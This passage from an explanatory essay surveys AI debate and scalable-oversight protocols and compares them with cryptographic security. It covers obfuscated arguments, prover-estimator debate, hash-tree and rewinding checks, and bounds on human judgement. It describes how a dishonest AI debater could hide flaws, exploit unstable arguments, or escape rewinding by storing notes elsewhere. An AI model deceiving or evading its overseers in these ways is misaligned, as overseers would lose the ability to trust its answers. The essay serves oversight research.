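Since X is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. It is the first if Y is true and the second if Y is false. Alice can defend each claim the same way, using a new statement in place of Y. If the claim she is defending is true, both new claims are true. After 20 rounds she has about a million claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which.

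The 2018 theorem avoids this problem because an unlimited Bob can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions that a debater could support with a complete written argument short enough for a program to check.

### Debates about physics

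The problem also arose in debates between people. *Writeup* describes experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019, with human experts standing in for powerful AI systems. One debater defended the right answer to a physics question and the other defended a wrong one, in front of a non-expert judge. A typical question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

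Early debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided difficult questions. In one debate, the honest side asked what would happen if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest side pretended not to understand and answered with a question of its own.

The researchers responded by making each round of the debate about one specific claim. They also introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved at the time of an earlier statement. The copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate, so a dishonest debater can't change the meaning of a claim to suit the latest objection. In debates between people, who can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. In theory, cross-examination extends what unlimited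 debaters can prove from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

None of this helped against obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater could apparently construct one for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the only way to find the flaws was to examine every claim.

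A judge could reject long arguments, but honest arguments were often long too. In two honest examples, the debaters had listed around 30 claims each before filling in even half of the argument. On the smallest claims, the two sides might disagree only about whether a claim was certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

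Experts often know an answer from concepts and instincts developed through experience. To convince a layperson, they have to build a different and much longer argument, and they may be no better than their opponent at finding a mistake in such an argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol in which the honest debater needs only limited computing power. In a related article, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), they hope that debate protocols can play a role in training AI systems similar to "the role played by cryptographic protocols in the design of secure computer systems". They want proofs that hold under clearly stated assumptions about computation and still describe how the systems behave in practice.

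Their basic protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her entire argument, including her predictions of what a person would say about each point that needs human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob here, because each of the argument's T steps is small enough for him to check, and he can go through them all. The honest debater, whether Alice or Bob, needs at most about T × log T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The amount of human judgement needed doesn't grow with T. The protocol is called doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

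The guarantee has two parts. Completeness means that Alice can defend a true claim whatever Bob does, and soundness means that Bob can defeat a false claim whatever Alice does. The basic protocol has both properties, so the honest side always wins.

People don't always agree, so a second version treats human judgement as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because she predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with her prediction. The honest debater now wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

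This version works well only if small errors in Alice's predictions have little effect on the conclusion. An average of many answers meets this condition, but whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because changing one answer changes the result. Even for the most stable conclusions, where an error in the predictions changes the probability of the conclusion by no more than its own size, the proof's constants are so large that the published protocol needs about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute.

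The guarantee of doubly-efficient debate requires a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An AI system might reach a conclusion in a million steps, each of which takes another million steps to justify to a person. Alice would have to write out all 10¹² steps. She would do far less work if she wrote only her own million steps, let Bob pick one, and expanded that one into a million more. But if Bob can't tell which step is wrong, Alice can again hide a flaw.

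*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims to have answered. In the divisor example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a divisor. Bob knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. This works only if he can create questions together with their answers, as Professor Grouse needed to do, and if Alice can't tell them from the real ones. For some problems he can't do this, and the researchers had no general solution.

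### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) drops the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, presents the argument. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

Alice first says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw then turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice scores if it matches her answer. In the version that the authors corrected in July 2026, each round then works like this:

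1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims, with a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule to it. If Alice said "too low", she scores the result, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, minus Bob's probability for the current claim. If she said "too high", she scores the reverse, and if she said "about right", she scores nothing.
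5. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's decision on whether the current claim is true replaces the random draw. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's. Later rounds count for more so that Alice can make up any points she lost earlier.

Suppose the main claim is true, and Alice supports it with three true subclaims, of which at least two must hold. There is one split before the judge decides. The opening is worth 1 point, the first round 1.5 and the last 2.25. If Alice is honest, her average scores are:

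| Bob's estimates | Opening | First round | Last round | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% for everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% for the main claim, 100% for each subclaim | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 40% for the main claim, 60% for each subclaim | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

In the second row, Bob contradicts himself, because his subclaims imply that the main claim is certain. In the third row, he is consistent, but the judge finds the chosen subclaim true when Bob had given it a probability of only 60%. In both cases he does worse than if he had told the truth. This is the completeness half of the guarantee, which holds even if Bob has unlimited computing power. It requires Alice to be able to answer all of her subclaims correctly and to choose subclaims that make the argument stable, a condition explained below.

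Now suppose Alice claims that a product of two large primes is prime. She splits the possible divisors into three equally likely ranges and says that no range contains a divisor. Bob has run his test, so he gives her main claim a probability of 0. He knows that exactly one range contains the divisor but not which one, so he gives each of the three possibilities a probability of 1/3. His estimates are consistent, and they give each range a 2/3 probability of containing no divisor.

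Alice scores nothing in the opening or the first round. She then chooses a range and says that 2/3 is too low. She can't do better than choosing at random, so two thirds of the time the judge finds no divisor and she gains 1/3 of the points available. The other third of the time the judge finds one and she loses 2/3 of the points, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" doesn't help her either. If she had truthfully said that the number was composite, she would have scored 1 point.

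Bob has defeated the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. The soundness half of the guarantee is that he can always do something like this. Averaged over many questions, Alice scores at most 1 point for each correct answer, plus a small error. Bob needs more computing power than Alice to do this, but the extra stays manageable if she uses only a few subclaims at a time.

### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

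In the divisor example, each range either contains a divisor or it doesn't, so the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1, and Bob's 2/3 is wrong for every range. An Alice with unlimited computing power could factor the number and win by pointing this out, but the limited Alice can't, so Bob's estimates are good enough.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had defined this kind of accuracy in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). Take a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain for each day. A tester sees a day's forecast together with either the actual weather or weather drawn at random from the forecast. The forecasts pass if, for every tester in some class,

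|Pr[tester says yes to actual weather] − Pr[tester says yes to drawn weather]| ≤ ε.

The definition of a pseudorandom generator compares a tester's answers in the same way. A stretched pad can be only one of at most 2¹²⁸ strings, but Eve does no better against it than against a truly random pad. Bob's estimates differ from the truth in every range, but Alice can't use the difference to score. Eve and Alice both have the information that would expose the difference, but not enough computing power to use it.

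The proofs work differently, however. The stretched pad is secure only if some problem is hard for Eve, and the proof shows that a successful attack would solve that problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't need to assume that any particular problem is hard for Alice. They start by giving Bob estimates that treat every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice has a test that can tell these estimates from the truth, they use it to correct them, and they repeat this until she has no such test left. If Alice learned to factor, the improved estimates would reflect that too.

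With q subclaims and an allowed error of δ, the number of corrections is at most about 4^q / δ², ignoring a constant factor. For three subclaims and an error of 1%, this is 640,000. For ten subclaims and the same error, it is about 10 billion, so q has to stay small. Reducing the error to 2⁻⁴⁰, a level that cryptographers might want, would take more than 2⁸⁰ corrections. The protocol therefore allows a much larger error than a cipher would.

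Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. It proves only that a good strategy of limited size exists for Bob. The authors hope that training will find one.

### Stable arguments

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. More precisely, it is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the resulting probability of the conclusion is within ρ × ε. If all the subclaims are true and each of Bob's probabilities is 1 percentage point too low, the largest possible errors are:

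| Rule | ρ | Error in the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 2 of 3 must hold | 1.5 | 1.5 points |
| All 3 must hold | 3 | 3 points |
| At least 50 of 99 must hold | 1.98 | 1.98 points |
| All 99 must hold | 99 | 99 points |

If an honest Alice uses an unstable argument, Bob can make a large error in the main claim look like small errors in the subclaims. Suppose the points are still 1, 1.5 and 2.25, but all three of her subclaims must hold. Bob can give the main claim a probability of 40% and each subclaim 80% without contradicting himself, by saying there is a 60% chance that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice then scores 0.4 in the opening, nothing in the first round and 0.45 in the last, for a total of 0.85. She would have scored 1 if Bob had been honest, so he gains by lying.

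The designers could prevent this by making the points rise more steeply. With ρ = 3, the points would triple each round. After 20 splits, the last round would be worth about 10 billion times as much as the first, compared with about 5,000 times for ρ = 1.5. Alice's reward for a correct answer would then be tiny compared with the random variation in the last round's points, and training would need an enormous number of debates to detect it.

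Stability is therefore necessary for the protocol to be useful, because without it Alice may be unable to defend a true answer. The protocol is still safe without stability, in the sense of the soundness guarantee that a dishonest Alice gains almost nothing from a false answer.

The 2025 definition of stability contained an error. The definition limited how wrong Bob could be about each subclaim's conditional probability, which is its probability given the answers to the earlier subclaims. Suppose three subclaims are true, and Bob gives each a 90% chance whatever the earlier answers were. A majority vote then seems to reduce the error from 10% to 2.8%. But Bob could instead say that all three are false together 10% of the time. Each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its probability taken by itself, is still 90%, but the vote now fails 10% of the time. If he says instead that exactly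 two are false 15% of the time, with each pair equally likely, the marginal probabilities are again 90% and the vote fails 15% of the time.

The old definition did not cover such coordinated errors. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, so ρ is 1.5 for this vote. The original theorem assumed that errors at least halve from one level of an argument to the next. The corrected proof allows errors to grow but limits how fast.

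Basing each point on a majority vote among several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument more stable. A programmer might run many tests to support the claim that some code works, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. But the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. If the same mistake affects most of it, the vote may be wrong, which also puts the safety of the result in doubt.

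Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, summarizes the protocol for other alignment researchers. In a discussion of the summary, Barnes praised the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading. Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the examples from 2020. A dishonest debater gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, but an honest one still can't defend a true claim if the only known argument for it needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed and added that later experiments had mostly been too weak to detect the problem.

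The protocol also relies on Alice and Bob having similar abilities. Irving explained in the same discussion that if Alice were a much stronger model, she might make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. Even when they are evenly matched, Bob's strategy is designed for a particular Alice, and the guarantee covers her average score, not every question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes these last two restrictions for the same class of stable arguments.

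## How much human judgement checking an AI requires

An oversight protocol is worth using only if it takes much less human judgement than checking the whole task by hand. Researchers have proved limits on how little human judgement is enough, and two of these limits are analogous to Shannon's theorem in cryptography. One applies to debates in which the honest debater has to search for the flaw, and the other to a single AI system that has to prove its own answers.

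### When finding the flaw costs nothing

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge needs to check very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits a judge must read to settle a debate. They describe the disputed computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes out the value of every gate, and the other, Bob, names one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and the values Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, this comes to log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates.

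No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on n bits of input, the judge must be able to reach any of them. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ positions, so k must be more than log₂ n. Even a slightly higher minimum would be hard to prove. If some problem in NP needed log₂ n + 6 bits, it would need a circuit of at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

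These figures leave out Bob's work. He has to find the wrong gate among a million, and the theorem assumes that he can.

### Searching at random for a lie

Li and colleagues count the human answers that Bob has to obtain or predict as well as those the judge asks for. In their example, an AI research agent says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking one she lied about, without reading any of the others.

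If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single lie could decide the vote, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it with a random pick.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends this reasoning to any rule for combining subclaims. Call a set of Alice's answers sensitive if reversing all of them would reverse her conclusion. Now give every answer a weight, which may be zero, so that each sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the answers is ρ. For a majority vote among 99 papers, only the papers that Alice says are supportive need any weight:

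| Papers said to support the claim | Lies needed to reverse the vote | Weight of each | ρ | Chance that one check finds a lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 50 | 1/50 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 1/17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 1/6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The first row matches the 1.98 in the previous section's table of stable arguments, because the two definitions are equivalent.

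Bob picks each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies form a sensitive set, since correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. The weights can be computed by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

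The protocol repeats this step:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses at once if her answers don't imply what she said about the current claim.
2. Bob computes ρ for her answers. If it exceeds a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and it becomes the current claim.

After d rounds, a person judges the current claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it. An honest Alice always wins if she can find an argument that stays within the limit. If her original conclusion is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from one false claim to another, so Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If the debate is run about ρᵈ × log n times, where n is the length of the question, she is very unlikely to escape detection.

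With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. About 7,100 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch it 99.9% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would take 9.5 billion judgements. With ρ = 1.98, about 210 debates would achieve the same 99.9% rate.

Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are false, so it doesn't matter that she can't locate the flaw either. But he may still be very unlikely to reach it. In the obfuscated argument about prime numbers, both of Alice's claims must hold at every split, so ρ is 2, and after a thousand rounds Bob's chance of catching her is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Limiting ρ to less than 2 would make Alice lose immediately, but an honest Alice with the same type of argument would lose too.

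### A minimum number of answers

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument. They consider an argument in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different. The checker sees all of Alice's subclaims, has an honest Bob's help, and can compute anything.

If the checker asks people m questions, there is a set of final answers that would reverse the conclusion if people had given the opposite ones, but that the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about. Alice argues the same way in either case. Unless the checker happens to ask about that set, the two cases look identical, and the checker's verdict must be wrong in one of them. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases, the checker needs

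m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ.

For ρ = 4 and five rounds, checking the AI with 90% reliability requires at least 820 human answers. The protocol achieves this reliability with about 2,360. Just as a faster computer would not help Eve read a one-time pad, it would not lower this minimum, because the missing information is in human answers that nobody has asked for.

The bound is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, even though the judge in that protocol asks a person only one question. Bob first compares every step of Alice's argument with his own prediction of what people would say, and the bound counts those predictions too.

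The paper concludes that debate can go further only if researchers stop modelling human judgement as a black box. Shamir's proof for PSPACE shows how much a checker can gain from seeing how a computation works. But doing the same for people would require something like reading the code behind their judgement, which the paper describes as implausible. It suggests that a milder departure from the black-box model might help, or that Bob might be able to exploit the limits on what Alice can compute.

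This result applies to a given way of splitting a claim. Alice may be able to lower the minimum by finding a less sensitive argument for the same claim, for example one that cites more independent evidence.

### One AI system with no opponent

Debate also requires one of the two systems to argue for the truth, which is a strong assumption if nobody knows whether any available AI system can be trusted. An interactive proof needs only one prover, but Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no efficient proof of this kind covers every computation that consults an oracle. They were studying cryptographic proofs about other proofs, with an oracle that gives random answers.

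Suppose Alice states whether people would answer yes to an odd or an even number of 1,000 questions, and their answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses. A dishonest Alice picks one question at random, pretends that people would give the opposite answer, and otherwise does what an honest prover would do. Changing one answer switches the count between odd and even, so her claim is false, but the judge can notice only by asking people that question. A judge who asks 100 of the questions notices at most 10% of the time.

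If honest provers convince this judge at least two thirds of the time, Alice succeeds at least 57% of the time. To bring this down to a third, the judge would have to ask people at least a third of the questions. More conversation with Alice wouldn't help, because her other replies are what an honest prover would say. Limiting her computing power wouldn't help either, since this lie takes hardly more computation than telling the truth. But in a debate, Bob could point to the question she lied about.

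In general, a judge may need a number of oracle answers proportional to t to check a computation of t steps. Without an oracle, existing cryptographic proofs let a judge check such a computation in time that grows only as a power of log t.

Those proofs depend on turning the computation into algebra. For example, the rule "x and y are both true" becomes the product xy, which gives the right answer when true is 1 and false is 0. The judge then tests the product with values such as x = 5 and y = 7. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair, but has no answer for a clause whose truth value is 5. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must therefore work with any oracle to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb, and it matters less where a program can do the judging.

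Some oracles have extra structure that makes efficient proofs possible. For example, if an oracle signs its answers, a prover can show that they are genuine. But when the oracle is human judgement, people would have to give and sign every answer, so signing would save time for the judge but not for the people answering.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues looked for conditions that a task involving human judgement might meet. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The odd-or-even example is not robust at all. A majority vote in which 66 of 99 people say yes still passes after any 16 answers change, so it can tolerate about 16% of the answers being wrong. Li and colleagues point out that ε-robustness limits ρ to roughly 1/ε.

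To mislead the judge about a robust computation, Alice has to misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers, so the judge can find a lie by testing a random sample. But if the judge just asked for entry 417 on her list, Alice could invent an entry on the spot that passes the test. She therefore has to fix the entire list before the judge asks for any entry, and the judge may not have time to read it.

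A hash tree solves this. Alice computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each pair of entries, then of each pair of hashes, and continues until a single 256-bit hash is left, called the root. With four entries a, b, c and d, the root is

H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

Alice sends the judge only the root. To reveal c later, she sends c with d and H(a, b), and the judge recomputes the root and checks whether it matches. With a million entries, she needs to send only about 20 extra values, or about 640 bytes if the entries are short.

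The protocol then works like this:

1. Alice works out every question and answer in the computation and sends the root of the list.
2. She proves that she knows a list with this root that leads to her conclusion, using a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992. The human answers are now just entries on a list, so this step consults nobody and standard methods apply.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and Alice reveals them.
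4. People answer those questions, and the judge rejects if any of their answers differs from Alice's.

For ε = 1%, the judge tests 200 entries. If more than 1% of the list is wrong, the chance that all 200 are correct is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Testing 2,000 entries lowers this bound to about two in a billion. If at most 1% of the list is wrong, robustness guarantees that Alice's conclusion is still right.

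Her remaining option is to reveal an entry that was not on the original list, which requires a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist because there are far more possible lists than 256-bit roots, and Alice could find one if she had unlimited computing power. For a good 256-bit hash function, the best general method of finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The proof is a reduction like those for ciphers, since any method Alice could use to cheat in this way could also be used to find collisions.

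### The price of security against any prover

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol with statistical soundness, meaning it catches even a prover with unlimited computing power. The hash-tree protocol is only computationally sound, so it catches only provers with limited computing power.

The comparison below leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. In it, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of human answers in the full computation, D is the length of the longest chain of steps, and d is the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers. For example, whether a fee is fair might depend on whether the customer is a business. The example figures are for n = 10,000, ℓ = 1,000,000, D = 100, d = 10 and ε = 1%.

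| | Statistical soundness | Computational soundness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's computing time | d × (εℓD + 1/ε + n) | 1/ε + n |
| In the example | about 10 million steps | about 10,000 steps |
| Human answers | d/ε | 1/ε |
| In the example | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rounds of conversation | d × D | a fixed number |
| In the example | 1,000 | a few |

Without a hash function, Alice commits to her answers with a checksum from the theory of error-correcting codes. No two lists that are both close to the true one have the same checksum, so Alice can't swap one for the other even with unlimited computing power. But the checksum gets longer as the number of wrong answers it must allow for grows. For 10,000 wrong answers in a million, it has to contain 20,000 numbers, whereas the root of a hash tree always has 256 bits. The hash tree also commits Alice to all the levels at once, while the checksum protocol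 has to work through them one at a time, because a wrong answer at one level changes which questions are right at the next.

This is the closest counterpart in AI oversight to the step from perfect to computational secrecy. The judge gives up protection against an opponent with unlimited computing power and assumes that hash collisions are hard to find, which saves a great deal of work. But limiting Alice's computing power would not have been enough, because the result of Barbara and colleagues also covers limited provers. Because of robustness, a small sample of answers is sufficient, and the hash function makes the protocol more efficient.

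### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that would change if a few of their answers did wouldn't mean much anyway. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This works less well for tasks such as the paper's example of a legal contract, in which every passage must be correct. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and nine people would judge each one. Asking nine people protects against scattered mistakes, but Alice can concentrate her lies on one clause. Five changed answers there could make a bad contract look acceptable, so the computation tolerates only four wrong answers out of 9,000, and the judge would have to sample about 4,500 of the answers.

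The judge also needs a full description of the computation in advance, even if running it would take far too much computing power. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice chooses how to split each claim as the debate proceeds. Chen and colleagues do not resolve how to check an AI system on a task that nobody knows how to describe step by step.

Their other protocol needs no robustness and only one oracle answer, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree, such as 3x² + 5. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers, and the judge compares them with the oracle at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree k agree at at most k points. If k is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false list of answers passes with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. Alice's commitment is secure if a certain lattice problem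 is hard.

Any database can be extended into a polynomial like this, so the protocol could check an AI system that answers questions from a large fixed collection of documents. The protocol doesn't suit human judgement, because the random point will almost never correspond to a question a person could understand.

### Rewinding the AI system

The judge can also erase Alice's memory to stop her from adapting her answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that whoever runs an AI system can save its state and restore it later. The judge saves Alice's state after she has worked out her list, asks for entry 417, and restores the saved state before asking for entry 902. Alice then has no memory of the first question, so she can't make her second answer fit her first. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination used saved copies of a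 debater for the same reason.

This protocol again assumes robustness and needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, but it has statistical soundness, meaning that even an Alice with unlimited computing power can get a false conclusion accepted at most a third of the time. The judge can lower that limit by repeating the protocol. The judge must read the description of the computation once, but can then reuse the result for every new input. The guarantee fails if Alice can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't restore, such as on an outside server.

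The paper questions whether oversight should rest on hardness assumptions, which AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny. It cites the 3-SAT algorithms from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a method that relies on those algorithms to find discrete logarithms on elliptic curves.

They tested their protocol on a majority vote of up to 67 million guesses about a handwritten digit. A simple image classifier made each guess after seeing only six pixels. The judge had to check a median of about 76 guesses to limit the probability of error to 2⁻⁴⁰. By the sampling formula above, 76 is enough only if about 30% of the guesses would have to be wrong to change the result. If 1% were enough to change it (ε = 1%), the judge would have to check about 2,760.

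Even with so few guesses to check, the judge saved time only when the vote involved more than about seven million guesses. At the largest sizes, Alice took about 60 times as long to produce the proof as to run the vote. The experiment used the classifier in place of human judgement, so it measured how long the protocol takes, not how well people can carry it out.

### When people make mistakes

All these protocols treat people's answers as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead assume that the person checking can be wrong. Each extra check then makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one.

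Human error could greatly affect the 200-entry test. If Alice is honest but people contradict her correct answers 1% of the time, she passes all 200 checks only 13% of the time. At an error rate of 0.1%, she passes 82% of the time. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more questions to tell people's mistakes from Alice's lies.

Smaller checks may help, because people are less likely to get them wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can sometimes be reliable enough when one large check with the same total effort is not. They haven't measured real people's error rates, and they cite a discouraging 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions of individual steps varied widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

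Asking more people evens out mistakes of this sort only if the mistakes are independent. The UK government's AI Security Institute identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. If most people misjudge the same kind of clause, a majority vote repeats their mistake, and Alice loses even if she honestly reports the right answer.

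## Does the comparison between cryptography and AI oversight hold?

Cryptographers limited the eavesdropper's computing power and obtained ciphers that people rely on every day. Debate researchers limited the debaters' computing power, and some of them hope for protocols that people can trust in a similar way. The analogy supports this hope only if debate shares the features that make encryption trustworthy:

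- A limit on computing power works in favour of the honest side.
- The guarantee survives as computers and algorithms improve.
- Outsiders can find out if the underlying assumption is false.
- The proof covers anything the opponent might do.
- Whoever reads the result reads it correctly.
- The property that the proof guarantees is the one people need.

### Whom hardness helps

Secure encryption with a short key is impossible against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, but limiting that power seems to make it possible. In AI debate, the limit had the opposite effect. The 2018 theorem relied on debaters with unlimited computing power, and limiting them created the problem of obfuscated arguments.

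A cipher gives the honest side a key. Bob chose the primes behind his RSA key, so he can decrypt a message that Eve could read if she could factor their product. In a debate about whether such a product is prime, nobody gives Bob, the honest debater, the factors. Alice can falsely argue that it is prime without knowing them, but Bob needs them to point out her mistake. If someone published a fast factoring method, RSA users would lose their protection and Bob would start winning the debate.

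Prover-estimator debate removes this disadvantage because Bob only has to give probabilities that Alice can't show to be wrong, rather than find the flaw. The difficulty of factoring now stops her from showing that they are wrong. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol doesn't need factoring to be hard, because if it became easy for both debaters, Bob could name the factors. The hash-tree protocol of Chen and colleagues is closer to encryption in this respect, since Alice could cheat the judge if hash collisions became easy to find.

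### A fixed margin or an even match

A phone can encrypt a message that a government data centre can't read, because encrypting it takes a few thousand steps and breaking the encryption takes about 2¹²⁸. Debate theorems express Bob's computing power as a multiple of Alice's rather than as a number of steps, so a discovery that helps both debaters equally leaves the guarantee intact. Ciphers lack this advantage, as the attacks of 2026 showed.

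But the multiple can be very large. Suppose Alice makes five successive splits into three subclaims each, with a stability of 1.5, and can nearly always find a suitable argument. To guarantee that she answers 95% of questions correctly, the proof allows Bob a circuit of about 50 billion gates for every bit of the question, ignoring a constant factor. Each gate may run Alice once. This is an upper bound, and a trained Bob might need far less. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether anyone can remove some of the factors in this bound or prove that they are necessary.

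Chen and colleagues object that two AI systems may not have equal abilities. In the divisor example, Alice would have an advantage if she had chosen the two primes herself. Suppose she claims that their product is prime and splits the possible divisors into three ranges, and Bob gives each range a 2/3 probability of containing no divisor. Alice knows which range contains a divisor, so she picks it and says that 2/3 is too high. The last round is worth 2.25 points, and she receives two thirds of them, or 1.5, for a false answer that should have earned her nothing on average.

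She would have scored a point more by telling the truth about the number and using the same trick, so in this case she still has no reason to lie. But her trainers can no longer tell from her score whether her answers are correct, which the theorem would otherwise let them do.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, answered a similar question in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. He said Alice and Bob should be the same or similar models, and Bob should have access to Alice's reasoning or context. Bob would then see the primes too, though a much stronger Alice could still outmanoeuvre him.

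Guarantees that assume no limits on Alice are the least vulnerable to growing capability. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob's minimum chance of finding a lie is the same however clever Alice is. Guan and colleagues' rewinding protocol also works against a prover with unlimited computing power. Both protocols instead restrict the argument, which must not depend on a few answers. They therefore resemble entropic security, which restricts the messages, more than computational security, which restricts Eve.

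### Testing the assumptions

Anyone can test a hardness assumption by publishing a problem and waiting for a solution. Epoch AI's *The Elliptic-Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem (ECDLP)* does this for a version of Diffie–Hellman that uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. An AI model receives a point P and a multiple nP and has to find n. The problem is somewhat easier than those in real use, but a model that solved it within an hour would probably have found a new attack, though it might instead have managed a brute-force search or exploited an accidental weakness in the chosen curve. A program only has to multiply P by n to check an answer.

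An unsolved challenge doesn't prove that the assumption is true, and someone who finds an attack may keep it secret. But a public solution would show that the assumption is false, and debate has no comparable test. ρ can be calculated for a given argument and a given rule for combining its subclaims, but researchers don't yet know how often people can find stable arguments for true claims in practice. UK AISI expects most practical computations to include at least one unstable point. For instance, a debater might misstate the question before presenting several good pieces of evidence. The existing theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows the correct answer at such points.

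Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the institute, proposed investigating this with a debate in which two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge cannot see, and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. The dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence here.

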